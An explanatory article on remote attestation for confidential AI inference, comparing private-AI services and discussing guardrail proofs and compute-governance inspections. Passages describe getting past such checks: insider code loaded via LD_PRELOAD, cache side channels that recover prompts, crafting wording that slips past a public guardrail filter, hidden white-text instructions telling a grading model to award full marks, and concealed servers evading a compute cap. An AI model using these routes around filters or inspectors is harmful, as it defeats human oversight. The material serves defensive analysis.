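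A verifier can require a minimum firmware version, which rules out machines that lack fixes for known flaws. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum version to require in the report as 0x1C (28 in decimal) for EPYC 8004 and 9004 processors and 0x5 for the newer 9005. The operator can't simply claim a higher number, because AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version.

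This defence has gaps. AMD (2026) lists fixes for BreakFAST, a set of flaws, one of which could let an attacker run code in the Secure Processor. On 24 September, AMD removed the version numbers for attestation from that advisory, which gives no reason for the change. The fixes come in the same firmware packages as those for Fabricked, but a verifier no longer has a published version number for checking whether a server is safe from BreakFAST.

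Fixes can also arrive after an attack is public. AMD lists Secure Processor firmware against Mior dated 12 August 2026, but it planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, a month after the disclosure. Server makers then have to issue their own updates, and operators have to install them. Requiring a minimum version does not stop TEE.fail or DDRop, because no version repairs the memory encryption.

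Revocation works only after someone discovers the theft. A thief who forges attestation reports on another computer leaves no trace on the server that lost the key, and Sakurai notes that a manufacturer may take time to act once a theft is reported. The thief can also buy a second server. On Intel machines, the owner can give the platform a new identity with a factory reset, and verifiers that keep their lists current will then refuse evidence under the old one.

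### Lists of approved chips

A verifier can accept only the chips on a list, rather than any genuine chip. Each Intel and AMD server processor has a unique identifier, which Intel puts in the certificate for the processor's key and AMD puts in the report. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can forge the measurements but not the identifier, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists and report that several blockchain projects were introducing them.

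Somebody has to vouch for the listed machines. Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, proposes TEE Anchor, in which any organisation can do so:

1. The organisation reads the chip's identifier from the machine's own evidence and checks that evidence against the manufacturer's root certificate.
2. It signs a certificate containing the identifier and publishes it.
3. The verifier checks the attestation evidence in the usual way.
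4. The verifier then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate, and can consult the organisation's own list of withdrawn machines.

Step 4 added about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, which is 36% of the time an ordinary evidence check takes. The prototype handles Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although the Arm test used an emulator. It does not cover GPUs, so the model owner would need a similar list for them.

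TEE Anchor also helps against relay and diversion attacks on connections, because the evidence has to come from a listed machine. But the paper's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. If the operator endorses its own servers, the hospital learns only that the operator holds them. The hospital already believed that, and the operator is the party it wants protection from.

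Other schemes also identify who holds a machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for registered cloud providers | SEV-SNP only, and probably not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| Azure's virtual TPM | Microsoft | The hardware evidence covers Microsoft's software layer, and outsiders cannot match that layer to its published source code |
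| AWS Nitro | AWS | AWS is the only root of trust |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Reading the TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the TPM adds weaknesses of its own |
| Proof of Cloud | Witnesses from several organisations | Somebody has to check each machine in person |

When the Ritual post appeared, Google Cloud did not sign any statement that an ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP machine was in its custody. Google's start-up firmware is public, so anyone could run it on their own TDX server and obtain the same measurements as a machine in Google's data centre. Confidential Space is different because Google signs its tokens.

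All these schemes keep out an attacker working from a private laboratory, but none of them stops a machine's holder from opening it. For more protection, the hospital can look for someone independent of the operator to vouch for the machine, such as a separate data-centre company that controls access to the racks. The Ritual post also suggests splitting secret data among several operators so that no single one can read it, though this slows computation and adds network traffic. Running the complete workload at several operators would help the hospital detect wrong answers, since one honest operator is enough to reveal a difference. But it would make the patient records less safe, because any operator could leak them.

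### The signatures themselves

The attacks so far steal a key or mislead the chip without breaking the signature algorithm. Intel's quotes use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method, with a 256-bit curve, and reports from AMD's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs use it with a 384-bit curve. A large enough quantum computer could work out a private ECDSA key from its public key. An attacker with such a machine would not need an interposer and could derive a manufacturer's private root key from the public key that every verifier stores. The attacker could then forge reports from any number of nonexistent chips.

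The measurements are in less danger. Quantum computers weaken hash functions but do not break them, and D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, consider SHA-384, which SEV-SNP and TDX already use, strong enough. They also give the sizes of the signatures that could replace ECDSA:

| Signature method | Size of one signature |
|---|---|
| ECDSA with a 384-bit curve, for comparison | 96 bytes |
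| FN-DSA | 666–1,280 bytes |
| ML-DSA | 2,420–4,627 bytes |
| XMSS and LMS | 2,500–12,000 bytes |
| SLH-DSA | 7,856–49,856 bytes |

An SEV-SNP report is about 1 KB, so an ML-DSA signature would be larger than the report it signs. The extra size is inconvenient for formats with fixed fields, but a few kilobytes matter little to a hospital sending long records.

D'Onghia and Lioy recommend hash-based methods such as LMS and XMSS for signing firmware, because their security depends on well-studied hash functions. For attestation, where the machine has to sign quickly, they favour FN-DSA based on an earlier comparison, although its standard was still unpublished when they wrote. They also want attestation systems to be able to change algorithms. Their architecture is a proposal. The US National Security Agency's guidance also prioritises quantum-resistant firmware signatures.

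D'Onghia and Lioy see urgency partly because attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. This threatens the hospital's recorded traffic more than its attestation, because a report forged in ten years cannot answer a nonce the hospital sent today. The problem for attestation is that servers stay in use for years. NVIDIA fuses an identity key into each GPU at manufacture, so the owner of an installed GPU probably cannot move that key to a new algorithm.

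## Judging a service that claims attested private AI

A hospital that doesn't want to assemble its own chain of evidence can use a service whose provider offers to do it. Several companies now run AI services that they describe as private even from themselves, and they point to attestation as proof. The word "attested" settles little, because the evidence might cover only the firmware, or the provider might write the reference values and check them itself. An assessor can work through seven questions:

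1. What does the evidence measure? The operator can change anything it leaves out.
2. Who publishes the reference values? A hash is informative only to someone who can inspect the software behind it.
3. Who verifies the evidence? A provider that checks its own machines is asking for trust.
4. Where does the encrypted connection end? Every machine that decrypts the prompt needs its own evidence.
5. Which keys exist outside the TEE, and who can change their policies?
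6. What leaves the TEE in logs, crash reports and metrics?
7. What happens when a check fails?

The order matters because a promise not to log prompts means little if the evidence doesn't identify the program that handles them.

### Five systems and their answers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs models too large for Apple's devices. Apple introduced it in 2024 on its own chips and extended it to Google Cloud in June 2026. Google's Private AI Compute does similar work for Pixel phones, and Meta's Private Processing does it for WhatsApp. The AI company Cohere sells businesses a dedicated copy of its models as Model Vault, and added confidential computing to it on 16 September 2026. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source research prototype of the same name, which runs on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

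The hospital could use only Model Vault or OpenPcc, since the other three serve features on phones. But Apple, Google and Meta have published much more about their designs, and outside auditors have examined Google's and Meta's. In the table, "check" means an outsider can confirm the answer, "partly" means some of it rests on the provider's word, and "trust" means nearly all of it does. The Apple column describes the system on Apple's own chips.

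| Question | Apple | Google | Meta | Cohere | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Check: all code on the server | Trust: programs, perhaps not all settings | Partly: VM images; auditors found a gap | Trust: "golden values" for hardware and software | Partly: the client's listed checks cover firmware and GPU |
| Who publishes reference values? | Check: Apple, in a public log, with the software | Partly: Google, as hashes only | Partly: Meta, in a log that Cloudflare keeps | Trust: Cohere, through Intel's service | Check: the provider, with source code |
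| Who verifies? | Partly: the user's device, with Apple's certificates | Trust: Google | Partly: the user's phone, with Meta's app | Partly: Intel, or the customer's own tools | Check: the user's client, with Intel's token |
| Where does the connection end? | Check: on the attested server | Trust: in a confidential VM, then onward to others | Partly: in the confidential VM | Trust: in the confidential VM | Check: in the confidential VM |
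| Keys outside the TEE? | Partly: none that decrypt prompts, but Apple approves new software | Trust: the key that phones rely on | Trust: keys that protect users' anonymity | Trust: the customer keeps its own | Check: none that decrypt prompts |
| What leaves in logs? | Partly: only predefined records | Trust: logs with user data removed | Trust: auditors reviewed the logging | Trust: source code to follow | Check: source code is public |
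| What happens on failure? | Check: the device sends nothing | Trust: servers refuse to connect | Partly: the phone checks before sending | Trust: timing of the checks unclear | Check: the client refuses, but allows old firmware |

### What the evidence covers

Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before its release and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. In one, the confidential VM loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used those files to set LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts. The insider's code would then have run inside the approved VM, and the phone would still have received the approved hash. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta addressed all the issues before release. However, Sardar and colleagues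 still consider the system's connections open to relay attacks.

Google's system may have a similar gap. NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing it and could not immediately tell whether some programs depend on configuration packages that Google's log does not track (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*).

OpenPcc's security analysis relies on measurements of the firmware, the kernel and the application. But the checks the paper lists for its prototype client include only one measurement from the CPU, MRTD, which identifies the firmware. If the client compares nothing else, a provider could add prompt logging to the inference program and still pass. Checking the runtime registers as well would let the client detect the change.

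Apple's design handles this question best. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that each server runs only code on a list Apple has signed for that server. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the server runs.

### Whether outsiders can see the software

Apple records the measurements of every production build in a public log that it cannot secretly edit, and the user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements appear in the log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days, or sooner if an update replaces it. A build that copied prompts could therefore run for weeks before any researcher could inspect it, though Apple could not remove its log entry afterwards. Researchers receive compiled programs and only part of the source code, so they can inspect a build but can't reproduce it.

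Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the equivalent log for Meta, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). Outsiders can audit the programs, the lists of revoked items and the identities of authorised machines, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, but the models and the system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) stay private. A researcher could notice that Meta had changed the instructions but could not read the new version.

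Google publishes hashes of its server programs, but when Private AI Compute launched in November 2025, it had not published the programs themselves. Anderson and colleagues found that auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to trace a hash back to its source code, so only people Google admits can do it. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

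Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere registers its approved values with Intel Trust Authority and plans to make its serving software open source. Until Cohere does so, a customer can confirm that its approved software is running but can't find out what that software does with a prompt.

### Who holds the power to approve a server

In Google's system, the phone relies on a public key that Google builds into its software. The private key stays in Keystore, Google's internal key service, and a server obtains the use of it as follows, according to Anderson and colleagues:

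1. The server that receives phone requests runs in an AMD confidential VM. It sends its attestation report to Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network.
2. Borg Prime checks the report and issues a signed token that soon expires.
3. The server presents the token to Keystore.
4. Keystore uses the private key on the server's behalf, and the server can then read the phone's data.

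On this account, the key has two protections, so a rogue administrator who steals a password or starts an altered server still can't obtain it. But Google runs the verifier and the key service, writes the reference values and designs the TPUs, its accelerator chips. Anderson and colleagues conclude that users are well protected from malicious insiders, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data, for instance by having Borg Prime approve a modified server. Google's brief promises that no one else, "including Google", can obtain a user's data, but the audit supports the narrower claim that no single employee can.

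The brief also describes the key differently, as a secret that Google gives to each server that passes attestation. That would make it a released key, which an exploit in the server could copy.

Anderson and colleagues consider Google's power unavoidable, since whoever designs a chip can add a hidden way for data to leave it. That is true of every TEE, but the chip's designer doesn't also have to run the service. An operator that uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware can forge the evidence only with a dishonest manufacturer's help or a hardware attack.

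When Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple chips, Apple makes the hardware, signs the software and certifies each server, although an outside observer monitors the inspection of new machines. On Google Cloud, the service uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that for any component that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of the Google machines it uses, so a key stolen from a server elsewhere would not be accepted. In June 2026, Apple said it would introduce these protections gradually during a summer preview.

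### Connections and keys

Apple's devices encrypt each request for a small group of servers, and the load balancers in between cannot read it. The Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying the servers' decryption keys. On Google Cloud, Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential VM that takes no outside input. This is a stronger form of the separation Kolga and Albers proposed for TLS keys.

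A prompt in Google's system passes through more machines. The first server sends it to a scheduling server, which sends it to the TPUs, and another server filters the answer. Google attests each of these machines internally, so the phone depends on a chain of checks that aren't visible to it.

OpenPcc creates one key pair when a server starts and uses it until the next restart. Each request carries the client's public key, so anyone who stole the server's private key could decrypt every request recorded since that server last started. Google's handshake avoids this problem by using fresh keys at both ends.

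Meta's attested connection ends inside the confidential VM, and the remaining keys outside it mostly concern anonymity. Meta issues anonymous credentials to WhatsApp users and routes their requests through another company's relay, which hides their internet addresses. Trail of Bits found that Meta could have rotated the keys for either step in a way that identified users. Apple and Google also use relays, but relays would do little for the hospital, because its records contain patients' names.

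### What gets out, and what happens on failure

Apple's servers have no general logging tool and no remote shell. Only predefined records and metrics can leave.

Google has switched off crash dumps, the copies of a program's memory that engineers use to investigate failures. Anderson and colleagues saw that a crash tool still displayed the programs' error messages, which would expose a prompt if a program included one in a message. Google replied that its logging removes everything except fixed text wherever user data is present. The auditors lacked the access to confirm this and instead watched a demonstration by screen share.

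Data can also leak without a log entry. Google's system doesn't pad its messages, so an observer can estimate the length of a prompt from the encrypted traffic. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes a more serious attack, TDXRay, which reconstructed users' prompts word for word from inside TDX machines. It did this without breaking encryption, by tracking which parts of the processor's cache the tokenizer used. OpenPcc runs on TDX and excludes side channels from its threat model. Cohere's service can also run on TDX.

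OpenPcc's client checks the token's signature, its claims and the server's key, and encrypts the prompt only if all three pass. But the claims check accepts servers with outdated firmware, an exception that an example policy also needs to accept Intel's sample token. The hospital should remove this exception from the client's check.

Anderson and colleagues found a function in Google's code that returns success even if it receives no successful attestation result. This should not happen in normal use, but they advised Google to make the function fail in that case. A policy that approves an empty list of GPUs has a similar flaw.

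Cohere told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner could not establish whether verification happens only once at machine startup or for each request. A report that arrives with the answer comes too late to protect the prompt, so the hospital would need to check a report before sending its first record.

### How OpenPcc compares the systems, and what it costs

*OpenPcc* grades six earlier designs on seven properties, using public documents only. The table gives the three industry designs and the paper's own system.

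| Property | Apple | Google | Anthropic's design | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption from user to model | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| No data kept after the answer | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| Builds that outsiders can reproduce | Partial | None | None | Full |
| User anonymity | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Remote attestation | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Operator differs from the party vouching for the hardware | None | Full | Full | Full |
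| Runs on hardware anyone can buy | None | Partial | Partial | Full |

The grades should be treated with caution because the team chose the properties and gave its own system full marks. The table also contradicts the paper's text twice. Google receives full marks for separating the operator from the hardware's guarantor, but the paper criticises Google for being both. Anthropic's design receives no marks for attestation, although the text lists it among the designs that provide attestation. Apple's last two grades cover only its own chips, not its expansion to Google Cloud.

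The other three designs are research prototypes, and two of them replace TEEs with cryptography. One of those two, THOR, computes on encrypted data and produces about 0.2 tokens a second.

The team measured OpenPcc's speed with an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. Obtaining a composite token took about two seconds, but the client can reuse it for five minutes. If N requests share a token, then:

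`attestation time per request = 2,032 ms ÷ N + 1.53 ms`

The client's own checks take 1.53 milliseconds. One user sending requests back to back could complete about 206 in five minutes, so attestation would average about 11 milliseconds per request.

Across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, OpenPcc increased the wait for the first token by a median of 6.73% and reduced output speed after that by a median of 3.78%. The wait grew most, by 28.9%, with a single short prompt.

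These figures look much better than the 34–39% loss in the Blackwell benchmark for a model of the same size, partly because OpenPcc's baseline was an unprotected server behind the same slow gateway. With 64 simultaneous requests and long prompts, the model alone produced 63 tokens a second for each user, but only 26 behind the gateway. The percentages therefore measure only the slowdown that confidentiality adds in this system. A hospital that now runs the model directly would see a larger drop if it switched to OpenPcc.

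### What attestation can establish about a model's conduct

Every check so far concerns which software handles the prompt. The hospital may also want to know that the model behaves well, for instance that a filter, called a guardrail, screens its answers for dangerous advice. A developer can advertise a guardrail without running it.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to expose this kind of false advertising. Their method works as follows:

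1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program that controls everything the AI agent receives and sends.
2. A TEE measures the wrapper as it starts. The developer then loads the agent, which stays secret.
3. For each request, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and requests a signed report containing a hash of the input and the answer.
4. The user compares the measurement with the public code and the hash with the answer received.

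The team tested the method with agents on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Verification caught every attempt to alter the guardrail's code, the report or the answer. Running inside the enclave increased response times by 34% on average, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

Unsafe content that the filter misses still gets a valid proof. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe content, so the other 46% would pass with a valid proof. A malicious developer can also study the public code to find wording that gets past the filter, or run the agent repeatedly until a misleading answer passes. A bug in the wrapper could let the unmeasured agent take control and skip the filter, so the team suggests restricting the agent to text instructions that cannot run as code. They write that their method "should not be interpreted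 or advertised as proof-of-safety".

The hospital still benefits, because a developer can no longer switch off the filter to save money. It should ask for proof of a guardrail that independent researchers have tested, as the team also advises.

Public decisions raise the same problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* considers an agency that uses a model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and the scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want evidence that the agency applied the declared rules to the proposal they submitted.

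In the proposed design, each evaluation produces a signed record containing hashes of the original file and of the cleaned-up text the model read, measurements of the model and the scoring rules, the time, and the result. An appeals board can use this record to detect a substituted model or an altered score. The cleaning step looks for hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page telling the model to give full marks, and reports what it finds.

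The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the hardware attestation doesn't cover it. An auditor has to repeat it on the original file and compare the hashes. Otherwise, the agency could drop an inconvenient page before the model saw it without being detected. Even a perfect record doesn't show whether the scores are fair. The design relies on bias studies, audits of the model and the human panel that makes the final decision for that.

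### Inspectors of AI agreements

Governments may one day agree to limit how developers train powerful models. An inspector would then have to check a developer's claims without seeing its weights or data. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 hardware mechanisms for this purpose, including TEEs. In principle, an attested workload could show an inspector that:

- a particular safety test produced a particular result;
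- a banned dataset played no part in training;
- the training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation.

The first of these is closest to practice. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot that tested a Gemini model inside Confidential Space. The evaluator could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the test prompts. Google also runs the cloud and signs Confidential Space's tokens, so an evaluator whose prompts contain state secrets might want another verifier.

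Ansari rates TEEs for training as still needing research and says their main limit is scale. He repeats an earlier statement by Petrie and colleagues that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support workloads that span several GPUs. That statement is out of date, since Blackwell supports confidential computing on up to eight GPUs at once. According to NVIDIA, Apple's service on Google Cloud already uses Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode.

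Eight GPUs are enough to test many large models, but a frontier training run uses thousands. A run on 10,000 GPUs would occupy 1,250 eight-GPU servers. Each server would need its own evidence, and the inspector would also need proof that all of them worked on the same model and took data only from one another. Operators replace failed servers throughout a long run, and each replacement would have to pass attestation before joining, because one unattested server could feed in a banned dataset.

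A harder problem is that attestation covers only the machines that someone presents. Suppose an agreement requires a licence for any run above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A developer declares 1,250 servers, and their evidence correctly adds up to 0.9 × 10²⁵. It also runs 250 identical servers in another building and combines the results:

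`0.9 × 10²⁵ × (1,500 ÷ 1,250) = 1.08 × 10²⁵`

The developer has broken the agreement even though every signature is valid. The hospital doesn't face this problem, because it cares only about the server that receives its records.

The inspector also faces a stronger opponent, because a government that wants to cheat owns the building and the hardware and can afford far better equipment than the $1,000 set-up that extracted Intel's attestation keys. It may also distrust evidence that relies on a foreign manufacturer's certificate. Ansari therefore argues that, since no chip can be completely tamper-proof, the goal should be to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspections do.

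Finding hidden machines takes other methods. Ansari considers physical inspections possible today, although they need many people and can't run continuously. A registry could track each advanced chip from the factory onwards. Chips could also answer signed challenges from servers at known locations, and the delay in their replies would put an upper limit on their distance from each server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a network for several years would cost under $1 million.

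To let inspectors check the training itself, a developer could save copies of the model at intervals. The inspectors could then rerun randomly chosen segments to see whether each one leads from one saved copy to the next. Researchers have not yet worked out a secure and efficient version of this. Chips that count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

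Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. If that works for much larger models, a developer could divide a run among many small sites, none of which would look like a frontier training run to an inspector.
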